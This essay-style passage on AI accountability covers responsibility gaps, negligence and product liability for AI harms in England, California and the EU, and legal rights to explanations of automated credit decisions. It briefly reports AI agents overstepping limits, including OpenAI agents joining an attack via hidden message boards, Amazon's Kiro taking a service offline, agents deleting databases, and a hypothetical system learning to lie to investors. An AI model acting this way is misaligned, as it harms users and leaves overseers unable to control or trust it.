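In some cases several people each deserve a little blame, but the total seems too small for the harm. In *Technologically blurred accountability?* (2018), Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer define responsibility gaps to include such cases, though they think everyday ideas of responsibility are robust enough to cope with new technology. One way to make up the difference is to blame the company itself.

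Christian List and Philip Pettit defend this in *Group Agency* (2011). They point out that a group can reach a judgement that most of its members reject. Suppose three managers must decide whether to release an agent. Company policy is to release it if the testing was adequate and the remaining risk is acceptable. The managers settle each question by majority vote.

| | Was the testing adequate? | Is the risk acceptable? | Should the company release it? |
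|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manager B | Yes | No | No |
| Manager C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority votes "yes" on each question, so the company releases the agent although two of its three managers think it shouldn't. If the release goes badly, the company can't say it opposed the release, as B and C each truthfully can.

Knowledge can also be divided among people in a company. At OpenAI, two groups of staff noticed the agents' message boards at different times, but the leaders who rebuilt the system in July did not know about the boards. Perhaps none of these people knew enough to expect serious trouble. Together they knew a good deal more, and the company is responsible for how warnings are passed on within it.

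Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also want blame to reach companies and regulators, for example after a crash involving a self-driving car. But they point out that bureaucracies and corporations can create gaps in blame even without AI, and they borrow a description of such entities as having "no soul to blame and no body to kick". Blaming the company solves the problem of scattered knowledge, but a company that shares every warning and takes every reasonable precaution may still cause a harm that nobody foresaw.

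Berber and Srećković (2023), in *When something goes wrong*, argue on more practical grounds that there is a responsibility gap. Investigators must establish that a decision was wrong, find the source of the error, determine whether anyone could have predicted it, and identify the responsible people from several teams. Each stage eliminates many cases. The people who build a system for courts may know little about parole, and the judge who uses it may know little about machine learning, so it is unclear which of them should have seen the problem. Berber and Srećković note that when a human judge decides alone, everyone at least knows whose decision it was.

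Many responsible people will probably never be identified. But failing to identify them does not mean that no one was responsible, just as failing to solve a murder does not mean there was no murderer. The difference matters because better records could help identify a responsible person but would not help where no one is responsible.

### Blame, answers and compensation

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the debate has run several problems together. They distinguish four gaps, and a missing explanation affects them unequally.

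| Gap | What is at stake | Their example | Effect of a missing explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Blame for wrongdoing | A car crash that no individual could predict or prevent | Indirect, since blame depends mainly on what people knew and did beforehand |
| Moral accountability | A person's duty to explain their reasons and actions to others | A doctor who can't explain an AI-assisted diagnosis to a patient | Direct |
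| Public accountability | Officials' duty to explain themselves to a public forum | A government that relies on private companies' AI systems | Direct |
| Active responsibility | The duty to prevent harm and promote shared goals | Engineers who look only at the technical benefits | Slight, since the duty applies before anything happens |

Compensation is a further matter, mostly for liability law. An insurer could pay the traveller for the missed wedding without knowing why the agent chose the wrong date, and a colleague could blame a manager for skipping the tests without knowing what happened inside the model. The missing explanation does most damage to answerability, the duty to give reasons to the people affected, because without it nobody can tell the traveller why the agent chose that date. Answerability covers both kinds of accountability in the table.

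Some critics of the responsibility gap think answerability survives too. Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that responsibility is a flexible practice that can take in new technologies. *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes* (2023) separates answerability from accountability and from attributability (roughly, whether an act expresses what someone is like), and concludes that AI systems don't undermine any of the three. This is convincing about who owes an answer. The traveller should obviously ask the travel company and the developer, but they may not have an answer to give her.

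### Is "we did not expect this" an answer?

Most accounts of responsibility focus on the person who acts, who needs to understand a system to use it responsibly. Coeckelbergh argues that explanation also matters because the person affected by the action, whom philosophers call the patient, can rightly demand reasons. He assumes that only humans can really give reasons, so the demand falls on people. A technical tool that explains a model's output is useful to the extent that it helps a doctor, judge or developer answer that demand.

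By this standard, "We did not expect this" explains little. The traveller learns what the developer believed before the booking, which helps the developer against a charge of bad intentions. But she doesn't learn why the agent booked the wrong date, and the statement would be equally true of any other unexpected error, such as a booking to the wrong continent.

But the traveller who asks "why?" is asking at least two questions: why the agent chose that date, and why the company let an agent book trips without a check on dates. The company's staff can always answer the second, because they made that decision and presumably had reasons for it. A developer who says only that the agent's choice was unexpected hasn't answered the second question.

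The agent's choice may remain unexplained even after an honest investigation. Coeckelbergh doesn't demand a complete causal history, and he thinks people should ask no more of AI developers than they ask of anyone else. A hospital that can't establish why a patient died can still tell the family what it examined, what it ruled out and what it doesn't know. That account respects the family and may be all that anyone can offer, but it excuses the hospital only if the staff kept notes and investigated properly. Similarly, a developer that threw away the transcript can't plead ignorance in the same way as one that studied it and found no explanation.

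Even a developer that did everything right has then met its duty to investigate but not fully given the traveller what she asked for. Most people would probably accept that after a missed wedding, but after a prison sentence or a death they may reasonably say that nobody should have handed the decision to a system whose choices nobody could explain. Coeckelbergh raises this doubt about military systems and high-speed trading, where decisions come so fast that it is always too late to ask why.

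### The machine as an excuse, and the nearest human

Calling a system "autonomous" can make it harder to determine who is responsible. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, complain that companies use the word to cut inquiries short. An explanation such as "the system acted autonomously" leaves out who set the permissions, designed the training and approved the release. They cite a 2024 case in which Air Canada argued before a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own bad advice, an argument the tribunal rejected.

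Their complaint is fair, but they overstate it when they say that a system's apparent decision always results from objectives and constraints that people chose. People chose the objectives and constraints at OpenAI too, but those choices don't explain why one agent stayed out of the attack while another joined it.

The opposite mistake is to blame whoever was closest. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", because the operator of an automated system absorbs the blame for a failure as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. When Amazon's coding agent Kiro took a cloud service offline, the company attributed the outage to "user error" because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. Medsker and Virmani reply that the engineer had no way to interrupt the agent, and that Amazon's rule requiring two people to approve changes had never applied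 to it.

The operator in Uber's test car is a less sympathetic example because she was looking down before the crash, so some blame was fair. But Uber had delayed the emergency braking and relied on one person to stay alert through long stretches when nothing happened. Blaming only her would have left Uber's decisions unexamined.

Medsker and Virmani suggest that an overseer deserves blame only if they have information about why the agent proposes an action and whether anyone can undo it, time to consider it, and the power to stop it. A traveller who has a minute to read "Porto, then a train, non-refundable" and a working "cancel" button has all of these. If the screen shows only a price and a countdown, the people who designed it are more to blame for a mistaken click than the traveller is.

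## Who is liable when nobody can show why the system acted?

Liability law determines who pays for a loss, and a company may have to pay even if nobody there deserves moral blame. Suppose a family asks an AI assistant to free up space on their laptop. The assistant deletes a folder with eleven years of photographs and empties the bin. The company that sells the assistant built it on another company's model. Neither company expected the deletion, and neither can explain why the assistant chose that folder over the old installation files beside it.

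If the family sues for negligence, it must show that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the loss. The companies can reply that nobody could have guarded against an act nobody foresaw. They can also argue that the family can't prove more care would have saved the photographs, because nobody knows why the assistant acted.

### How exactly must a company foresee the harm?

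Courts ask whether a reasonable person would have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred, not whether anyone could have foreseen exactly how it would happen. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh left an open manhole under a tent with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell into the hole while two boys were exploring, causing an explosion that badly burned one of them. The boy won because anyone could have expected a lamp to burn a child, even though nobody could have expected an explosion.

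The injured man in *Doughty v Turner* (1964) lost. A worker had knocked a cover into a vat of extremely hot liquid. A splash was foreseeable, but the man was burned a minute or two later by an eruption, caused by a chemical reaction that nobody then knew was possible. Both victims suffered burns, which were foreseeable in both places, but the second court described the harm more narrowly.

The family's case also depends on how the harm is described. Lost files are an obvious risk of software that can delete files, while "an assistant mistakes photographs for clutter and then empties the bin" sounds much harder to foresee. The Law Commission uses a broad description for its household robot, which injured an infant for reasons nobody could establish. Any robot that moves around a home with an infant in it might foreseeably hurt the infant somehow, even if the chance is tiny. But everyone expects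 autonomous systems to do unexpected things, so a broad description might make all the harm they cause foreseeable, and the test would no longer protect anyone from liability.

A company that should have foreseen a risk is still liable only if it failed to take reasonable precautions. The American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in 1947. A company is careless if it omits a precaution for which

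B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. Suppose the assistant wrongly deletes something valuable in one session out of 100,000, at an average cost to the family of £2,000. P × L is then 2 pence per session. If the company could have prevented nearly all of these losses by keeping deleted files for thirty days, at a tenth of a penny per session, it was probably careless not to. English courts weigh the same factors, though without the formula.

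In *You could be liable for not using AI*, Mandagere (2026) reports the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's warning that a claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found it difficult to predict how the system failed. This matters most for precautions aimed at a particular fault. A bin that keeps deleted files for thirty days, though, protects the photographs whatever made the assistant delete them, so the company didn't need to predict the reason.

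### What did the programmer know?

Some legal claims depend on what a party knew rather than how careful it was. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore case about cryptocurrency trading, both sides had left the trading to computers. In April 2017, a fault on Quoine's exchange left too few orders for B2C2's program to calculate a price. The program instead used a fallback price set by its programmer, ten bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the market rate. The trades went through because Quoine's platform was automatically closing other customers' positions at the time. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

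The trades would have been void if B2C2 had known that the traders on the other side were mistaken about the price. A program doesn't know anything in the legal sense, so in 2020 a majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer knew from when he wrote it until the trades. He had not set the price to exploit such a mistake, and Quoine lost.

This approach worked because the program was deterministic. It did only what its programmer had written, so a court could ask him what he had in mind when he chose the number ten. In the case of the family's photographs, nobody at either company chose to delete the folder, and the engineers knew nothing about the deletion in advance. The same would be true of almost any behaviour that a system learned in training. A test of the programmer's knowledge would therefore clear developers in the cases where their systems are hardest to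 predict.

Mandagere reports that, for software that learned its behaviour, the Taskforce cites *Quoine* but expects courts to focus on the data the developers supplied and how they tested the results. That approach suits negligence, which concerns what people did, but it doesn't help where the law requires actual knowledge. In the UK, for example, it is a crime to induce someone to invest by knowingly or recklessly making a false statement. The Law Commission thinks the offence may be hard to prove against its hypothetical investment firm, whose AI system learned to lie to investors in messages that no employee read.

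### Proving the cause

A claimant normally has to prove that the loss would not have happened "but for" the defendant's carelessness. The standard of proof in a civil case is the balance of probabilities, which means a likelihood of more than 50 per cent.

How much the system's opacity matters depends on what the family alleges. If it alleges that the assistant should have asked for confirmation before deleting the photos, the court has to decide whether a parent who saw "Delete Family Photos?" would have clicked "no", which it can do without knowing anything about the model. If the family alleges careless training, the court has to decide whether a better-trained model would have spared the folder, and so has to ask why this one didn't. The family's lawyers would do better to focus on the missing safeguard.

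If the family does need evidence about the model, it may be expensive. The Law Commission expects claimants to need experts, who may then find that the technical details are trade secrets. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a law firm's summary of the Taskforce's final statement, experiments could help to prove causation, including simulations that compare different inputs or safeguards. One such experiment would be to run the assistant repeatedly with and without a suspect instruction.

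Missing records can count against the company that should have kept them. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), an employer had never measured the noise said to have damaged a seaman's hearing. The Court of Appeal held that judges should view a claimant's evidence generously, and the defendant's critically, when the defendant's breach of duty made the facts hard to prove. Mandagere reports that the Taskforce expects courts might do the same for someone harmed by AI if a developer failed to record inputs it should have recorded.

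Another difficulty is that statistics can show that carelessness caused harm without showing which losses it caused. Suppose careless training raised the rate of wrongful deletions from 2 to 3 per 100,000 sessions. The carelessness then accounts for one deletion in three. Each family can show only a 33 per cent chance that carelessness caused its loss, so every claim fails, even though the company caused a third of the damage.

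English courts have occasionally relaxed the rule. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), several employers had exposed workers to asbestos, and the workers developed mesothelioma, a cancer it causes. Nobody could prove scientifically which employer's asbestos was responsible, so the House of Lords accepted proof that each employer had materially increased the risk. The Taskforce thinks the opacity of AI might lead a court to reason similarly. But A&O Shearman notes that courts have not applied *Fairchild* outside personal injury, so a family that lost photographs would need a new decision extending it.

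The companies might also argue that the assistant's own decision broke the chain of causation between their carelessness and the loss. Mandagere reports that the Taskforce answers this argument by comparing an autonomous system to a child. An adult who leaves matches with a toddler can't usually escape liability by pointing out that the toddler chose to strike one. The comparison holds as long as the assistant's independence was part of the risk the companies created, even if the assistant doesn't have a child's mind.

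### Where English law may leave a gap

The Taskforce's statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, concerns harm that nobody caused deliberately. It has no binding force, and few cases about AI have reached the courts. Its main conclusion is that contract and negligence law can deal with such harm. *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* by Whittaker, who served on the expert group that supported the drafting, summarises the statement's view. A careless user is probably liable, and so is the developer of an application with a narrow purpose. The developer of a general-purpose model usually isn't liable for uses that it could not foresee.

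In its summary of the statement, Pinsent Masons, another law firm, reports that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable. A&O Shearman reports that the Taskforce concedes courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable at higher levels of autonomy unless the law develops. These statements are compatible because, as the user does less, the developer becomes the obvious person to sue, but the system's behaviour also becomes harder to predict and explain, which makes the claim harder to prove.

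Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, discussed two possible "liability gaps" at the launch, according to the Law Gazette. One arises when an AI system causes harm even though using it was reasonable. The other is the difficulty of proving causation, which he considers more theoretical than real because courts have found ways around it, for example in mesothelioma cases.

A comparison with human workers shows the gap in liability for harm without negligence. If a technician from a computer shop had carelessly deleted the photographs, the shop would have had to pay even if it had trained and supervised him perfectly, because vicarious liability makes an employer answer for an employee's wrongs. An AI system is not a legal person and can't commit a wrong, so nobody is vicariously liable for it. A shop that replaces the technician with an AI assistant could therefore owe its customers less for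 the same mistake.

A hospital owes its patients what lawyers call a non-delegable duty. A&O Shearman reports that a National Health Service trust could be liable for a fault in another company's diagnostic tool even if the trust took all reasonable steps. The patient would not have to work out which of them was at fault, and the trust would have to seek a contribution from the developer.

The Consumer Protection Act 1987 also makes producers of defective goods strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of carelessness. It covers the Law Commission's household robot, because a robot is a physical product, but probably not an assistant supplied purely as software. The Law Commission announced in July 2025 that it would review this. Its separate discussion paper, published the same month, proposes no reforms and stresses that a gap is not necessarily a defect in the law, since people also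 cause harm to others without anyone being liable.

### California bars one defence

In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about fares to his grandmother's funeral. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount because its rules required him to apply before the flight. It argued that he should have followed the chatbot's link to the correct policy, and that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia rejected both arguments and awarded him 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages and fees. It held the airline "responsible for all the information on its website", whether a chatbot or an ordinary page supplied it.

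Moffatt needed to show only what the chatbot had told him, that he had relied on it and that the airline had not taken enough care over its accuracy, so nobody had to find out why the chatbot gave the wrong answer. This makes the case a poor guide to the deleted photographs. Even if a court treated an assistant's action as the company's own, as it can with a chatbot's words, that would not show that the company had been careless.

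The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) uses the case to explain why the state needed a new law. Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from asserting that the system "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with this argument but wanted to rule it out in advance.

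TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts would read the bill as barring all evidence about how an AI system behaved. The California Legislature addressed this in the final text, which still lets defendants raise any other affirmative defence (a reason for escaping liability even if the claimant's allegations are true). They may also offer evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people.

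The barred defence is hard to distinguish from the permitted evidence. A company can't escape liability by arguing that the assistant deleted the files by itself, but it can use the same transcript to argue that no reasonable company would have expected an assistant to delete them. The second argument leaves the company's own conduct open to examination, so the family can answer it by pointing to earlier deletions or a missing safeguard.

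AB 316 doesn't make either of the family's two problems easier. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill but wanted California to go further, told the committee that the bill left the claimant's burden of proof unchanged.

### The European Union drops the question of fault

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and imposes liability without fault. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. It expressly treats software, including AI systems used over the internet, as a product and the developer as a manufacturer.

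Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect. Courts must consider, among other things, the product's reasonably foreseeable use and any ability to keep learning after release. The provision on learning fits agents with lasting memory better than the many models that stay fixed after training. But under the recitals, which explain the articles, a manufacturer whose design lets a product start behaving in ways nobody expected should still have to pay for any resulting harm. Warnings don't make an unsafe product safe, so a notice that "the assistant may delete important files" won't protect the company.

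Under Article 9, once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose evidence. This may include documents that the company must compile for the purpose, and the court can require them in an easily understandable form. The order must be proportionate, and judges can protect trade secrets. But a company can disclose only evidence "at its disposal", which might not include a transcript it never stored.

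The most important provision for opaque systems is Article 10. The claimant still has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link, but the court must presume a defect if:

- the company fails to disclose evidence as ordered
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that damage
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage

The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if proving them would be excessively difficult and the claimant shows that they are likely. The recitals give the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain an AI system's inner workings. The claimant also doesn't have to explain how the system's features make proof difficult. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

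The directive doesn't define "likely", and its effect may differ between countries. It could help claimants a great deal where judges normally demand near certainty. It may change little in Ireland, where judges already ask only whether something is more likely than not, unless courts decide that "likely" sets a lower standard.

Article 11 provides a defence if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect while the product was in the manufacturer's control. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available to anyone, so it isn't enough for the developer to show that its own engineers were surprised. A manufacturer that can still update its software generally keeps control of it, and can't avoid liability by showing that a software defect within its control appeared after the sale. Article 18 lets member states remove the defence of undiscoverable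 defects, within limits.

It is less clear whether the developer must have been unable to discover the kind of failure or only the specific instance. Its engineers may have known that agents sometimes delete the wrong files but been unable to find the input that would make their own product do it. The English High Court considered a similar question under the 1985 rules in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), where patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. The suppliers knew that some blood carried the virus but at first had no test to show which bags did. The judge rejected the defence because the risk itself was known. On this reasoning, a developer that knows about a kind of failure can't use the defence because it couldn't foresee a particular instance. European courts don't have to follow the decision, but the public record of agents deleting databases would make it hard for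 the developer of the family's assistant to use the defence.

A separate proposal from 2022 would have helped people who sue for carelessness rather than for a defect by letting courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Each country's own law therefore still mostly governs claims based on fault.

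### The family's claim in three places

Suppose that the family bought the assistant in 2027, and that the law in each place is still as it stands now.

| | England | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the family prove carelessness? | Yes, because the assistant is pure software | Yes in negligence; perhaps not if the court treats software as a product | No, but it must prove a defect or have the court presume one |
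| Can the company argue that it did not expect the deletion? | Yes, if no reasonable company would have expected a loss of that kind | Yes, but not that the assistant caused the loss autonomously | Only by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect |
| What if nobody can show why the assistant did it? | The family may fail, unless a missing safeguard or missing records help it | The same burden of proof as in other cases | The court must presume the defect, the cause or both if they are likely and too hard to prove |

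In England, the family would start with its contract. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 gives consumers a remedy when digital content they have bought damages their other files, but only if reasonable care would have prevented that kind of damage. So the missing thirty-day bin would again be the family's best argument. In California, the company could use the surviving defences to argue that the parents were partly at fault for giving the assistant access to the whole laptop.

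The family's position is strongest in the EU. An assistant that destroys photographs when asked to free up space plainly lacks the safety people expect, and a court might call this an obvious malfunction. The company couldn't rely on a contract term that excludes liability for lost data. But the family may not receive much. The directive covers the cost of restoring the files, and if a free backup exists, there may be no financial loss. Payment for the photographs' sentimental value depends on national law. If the mother also kept business invoices in the folder, the directive doesn't cover their loss because she used them for work.

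These limits exclude many of the decisions that have caused trouble so far. Agents deleted databases of business data at PocketOS and for Jason Lemkin, but for lost data the directive compensates only natural persons, and only if the data was private. A traveller who misses a wedding because an agent booked the wrong date has suffered no injury or damage to property or data, so she would need a claim in contract or negligence.

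### Do strict rules deter useful products?

A developer could object that liability without fault punishes companies that did nothing wrong. Companies that fear unpredictable claims might withhold useful assistants or charge more for them. Small companies would suffer most because they can't easily afford a large claim. The presumptions make this worse, since a developer that can't explain its own system may be unable to rebut them even when something else caused the loss.

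Some of this fear is exaggerated. If the thirty-day bin reduces wrongful deletions to one in two million sessions, and each causes a £2,000 loss, compensating every family costs a tenth of a penny per session. Strict liability makes the company pay, and it can spread the cost across all its customers, whereas negligence law would leave the losses with the few families affected. The cost per session is large only if the product remains dangerous after every reasonable precaution, and then a higher price gives buyers accurate information about the danger. Strict liability also gives the company a reason to look for precautions that no court would have thought to require.

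The directive's drafters argue that clear rules will encourage companies to adopt AI. The Law Commission notes that legal uncertainty can prevent projects from starting by making insurance hard to obtain. Both points support clear rules more than strict ones, because a rule that companies are never liable would be equally clear. The drafters' stronger argument is that strict rules are fair, because manufacturers choose to sell their products and know more about them than the people the products injure.

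The objection has more force when a product's benefits go to people who don't pay for it. A free tool that spots early signs of disease could save many lives, yet claims over a few errors could still bankrupt its maker. The directive partly addresses this concern by exempting free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. It also lets a manufacturer that uses a small software company's component agree not to recover compensation from that company, although the injured person can still sue either of them.

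Fault-based rules can also discourage useful behaviour. A&O Shearman points out that, on the Taskforce's view, an English developer that issues safety updates may be more likely to owe its users a duty of care, which gives it a reason to stop issuing them. The firm thinks the risk of claims for failing to fix a known danger will usually outweigh this disincentive.

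## What explanation can a person affected by a decision demand?

A plumber in the European Union applies online for a loan of €12,000, and the bank refuses within seconds. He earns €31,000 a year, has never missed a payment and moved to a new flat eight months ago. The bank relies on a scoring model that another company trained on past loans. That company can see that the model gave him 570 points when the bank requires 600, but it can't explain why his details in combination led to a low score. A refusal like this rarely causes a loss that a court would compensate, but the plumber has a legal right to a reason, which is mostly what he wants.

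Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The decision must rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. If a company needs such a decision to enter into a contract, Article 22 also lets the person give their view, contest the result and ask for a human to step in.

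In a 2017 paper, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi distinguished explaining how a system functions from explaining a specific decision, and argued that the GDPR required only a general account of the system. In February 2025, the EU's highest court ruled that it requires more.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known in the judgment as CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When CK asked how it had assessed her, Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that suggested very good credit, which didn't fit the refusal.

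An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that CK was entitled to a better explanation, but she had to go to a second court to enforce the ruling. That court's expert thought CK needed her own data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information.

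In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the decision-making mechanism and its result. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people couldn't follow them. The plumber's bank therefore couldn't satisfy the court by printing out the model's numbers, and it couldn't refuse to answer on the ground that the model is too complicated.

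The words "actually applied" require the explanation to be faithful. If Dun & Bradstreet gave the operator one assessment and described a different one to CK, it must explain how it reached the one it gave the operator, even if "equal weighting" sounds sensible.

CK might still be unable to check the answer herself. If a company believes that a full explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to a court or a data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. The judges rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. Review by a court or authority is sensible, but it depends on an official having the time and expertise to examine a scoring model, even when the dispute is about a €10 phone contract.

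CK's case also raises the question of who made the decision, since the operator refused her but another company calculated the score. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a commentary by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that the court had dealt with this in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment. Producing a credit score counts as an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. In that case, the scoring company has a duty to explain even if it only supplied the score.

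### "Approved if you earned €3,000 more"

The judges suggested one form of explanation that a national court could accept for credit scores, which is to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed it in 2017 as a way to explain decisions without opening the model. For an applicant with data x and a model that gives the score f(x), the task is to find altered data x′ that

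minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≥ 600

where d measures how large the change is. The bank only has to run the model on altered applications, so it can do this even if nobody understands the model's internal workings. Suppose it raises the plumber's income in small steps, leaves everything else alone and finds that the model approves him at €34,000. It can then truthfully write to him, "We would have approved your application if your income had been €3,000 higher."

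Two very different models could produce that letter. Model A starts at 260 points and adds 10 for every €1,000 of income. Model B gives the plumber 620 points but subtracts 50 for any applicant who both earns less than €34,000 and has moved home in the past year.

| Application | Score under Model A | Score under Model B |
|---|---|---|
| The plumber's own | 570 | 570 |
| The same, with an income of €34,000 | 600 | 620 |
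| The same, without the recent move | 570 | 620 |

If the bank uses Model A, the plumber needs a higher income to get the loan. If it uses Model B, a colleague on the same wage who hasn't moved would get the loan, and the plumber would get it if he applied again in four months. The letter is accurate in both cases, but under Model B it leaves out the fact he would find most useful, which is that he can qualify by waiting.

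A second counterfactual, about the move, would distinguish the two models but wouldn't explain why Model B penalises the combination. Perhaps people on modest incomes do struggle with repayments after moving. Or perhaps the training data included a new housing estate where many borrowers defaulted after a local factory closed. In the second case, the rule would have little to do with the plumber, and he would have a much better argument for contesting the refusal. Finding out which explanation is right would require a study of the training data, which the bank doesn't have.

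In a 2020 paper on the hidden assumptions behind counterfactual explanations, Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan pointed out other weaknesses. A change in one fact about a person usually changes others. If the plumber earns €3,000 more by changing employer, he will have spent less time in his job, and a model that takes this into account may reject him again. The lender also chooses which of many true counterfactuals to disclose, and may have replaced the model by the time he reapplies.

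It is uncertain whether the letter about income would satisfy the GDPR. The judges said only that the national court could find such information sufficient, and they required an account of the principles actually applied. A bank that knew about the penalty for recent movers and mentioned only income would probably not meet that requirement, but one that had never tested the effect of the move could claim to have told the plumber everything it knew. If courts accepted that claim, banks would have a reason not to investigate their own models.

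### When a loan officer makes the final decision

If the bank's loan officer had carefully reviewed the score before refusing, the decision would not have been solely automated, and the GDPR right would probably not apply. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers such a decision because it requires only that someone took it "on the basis of" an AI system's output.

According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the European Commission's copy of the text, the right belongs to anyone affected by such a decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must be one of the high-risk systems in Annex III of the Act, which cover areas such as education, employment and access to public benefits. Article 86 excludes the critical infrastructure systems on that list. *New application dates high risk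 AI system rules*, from the leasing trade body Leaseurope, confirms that assessing a person's creditworthiness counts as high-risk. The person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, argues that it may have limited practical effect beside the GDPR. That underrates the common cases in which a loan officer is involved. A more serious weakness of the right is that a bank could explain the system's "role" by writing that the score was one of three things the officer considered, without explaining the score. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, takes the stricter view that the explanation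 must enable people to challenge the decision effectively.

For now, the plumber can't use Article 86. The AI Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, and Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a copy of the amended provision on dates, does not list Article 86 among the postponed parts. But the reform known as the AI Omnibus, published as the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. While the reform was still a proposal, the Commission explained in slides circulated as the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025) that no system would count as high-risk until the classification rules applied, so nobody would owe an explanation under Article 86 before then.

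Older models may be exempt for longer. Under the amended transitional rules in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the Act covers operators of high-risk systems already on the market only if the systems' designs change significantly after the relevant date. On that wording, a bank that keeps using a model from before December 2027 might never have to give the plumber an explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their designs don't change, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's chart *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

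The GDPR right applies in the meantime, though it may change too. BEUC's *EU adopts the AI Omnibus* (2026) warns that a proposed reform of the GDPR would make it harder for people to find out how companies use their data.

Article 86 also places the duty to explain on the deployer, here the bank, rather than on the company that trained the model. This helps the plumber, who knows his bank and has probably never heard of the developer, but a deployer may be unable to explain the decision. The bank, like the travel company that rents its model, can at most rerun the model with altered data. For anything more about the score, it must ask the developer, which in this case doesn't know either.

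### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, have required American lenders that refuse a credit application to state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. A lender can't say only that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The duty applies whether a person, a formula or a learned model made the decision, so American applicants don't have to show that the process was fully automated.

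The explanation a lender must give is short. The official commentary on Regulation B suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and it doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a reason such as "length of residence" is enough.

If the plumber lived in Ohio and his lender used Model B, the lender would have to divide the 50-point penalty between two factors that carry no penalty separately. SHAP, the method that averages over the order in which factors are added, would assign 25 points to each. His letter would list "income" and "length of residence", whereas under Model A it would list only "income". He would therefore learn from the American letter that the move mattered, which the European counterfactual didn't show. He wouldn't learn what income would have been enough, or that the two factors count only in combination.

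In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, stated that a lender can't avoid giving specific reasons by claiming that its model is too complicated or opaque for it to identify them. The European judges later reached a similar conclusion. However, a circular only sets out the agency's reading of the law, and the agency has since cut back on guidance in general. In May 2025, under new leadership, it withdrew 67 guidance documents and said that it would issue new ones only where they were necessary and would make compliance less burdensome.

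Applicants therefore can't count on the agency to enforce the position in its 2022 circular. But the Act and Regulation B still require lenders to give specific reasons and contain no exception for complicated models, so a court could reach the same conclusion without relying on the circular.

### People who were not the subject of a decision

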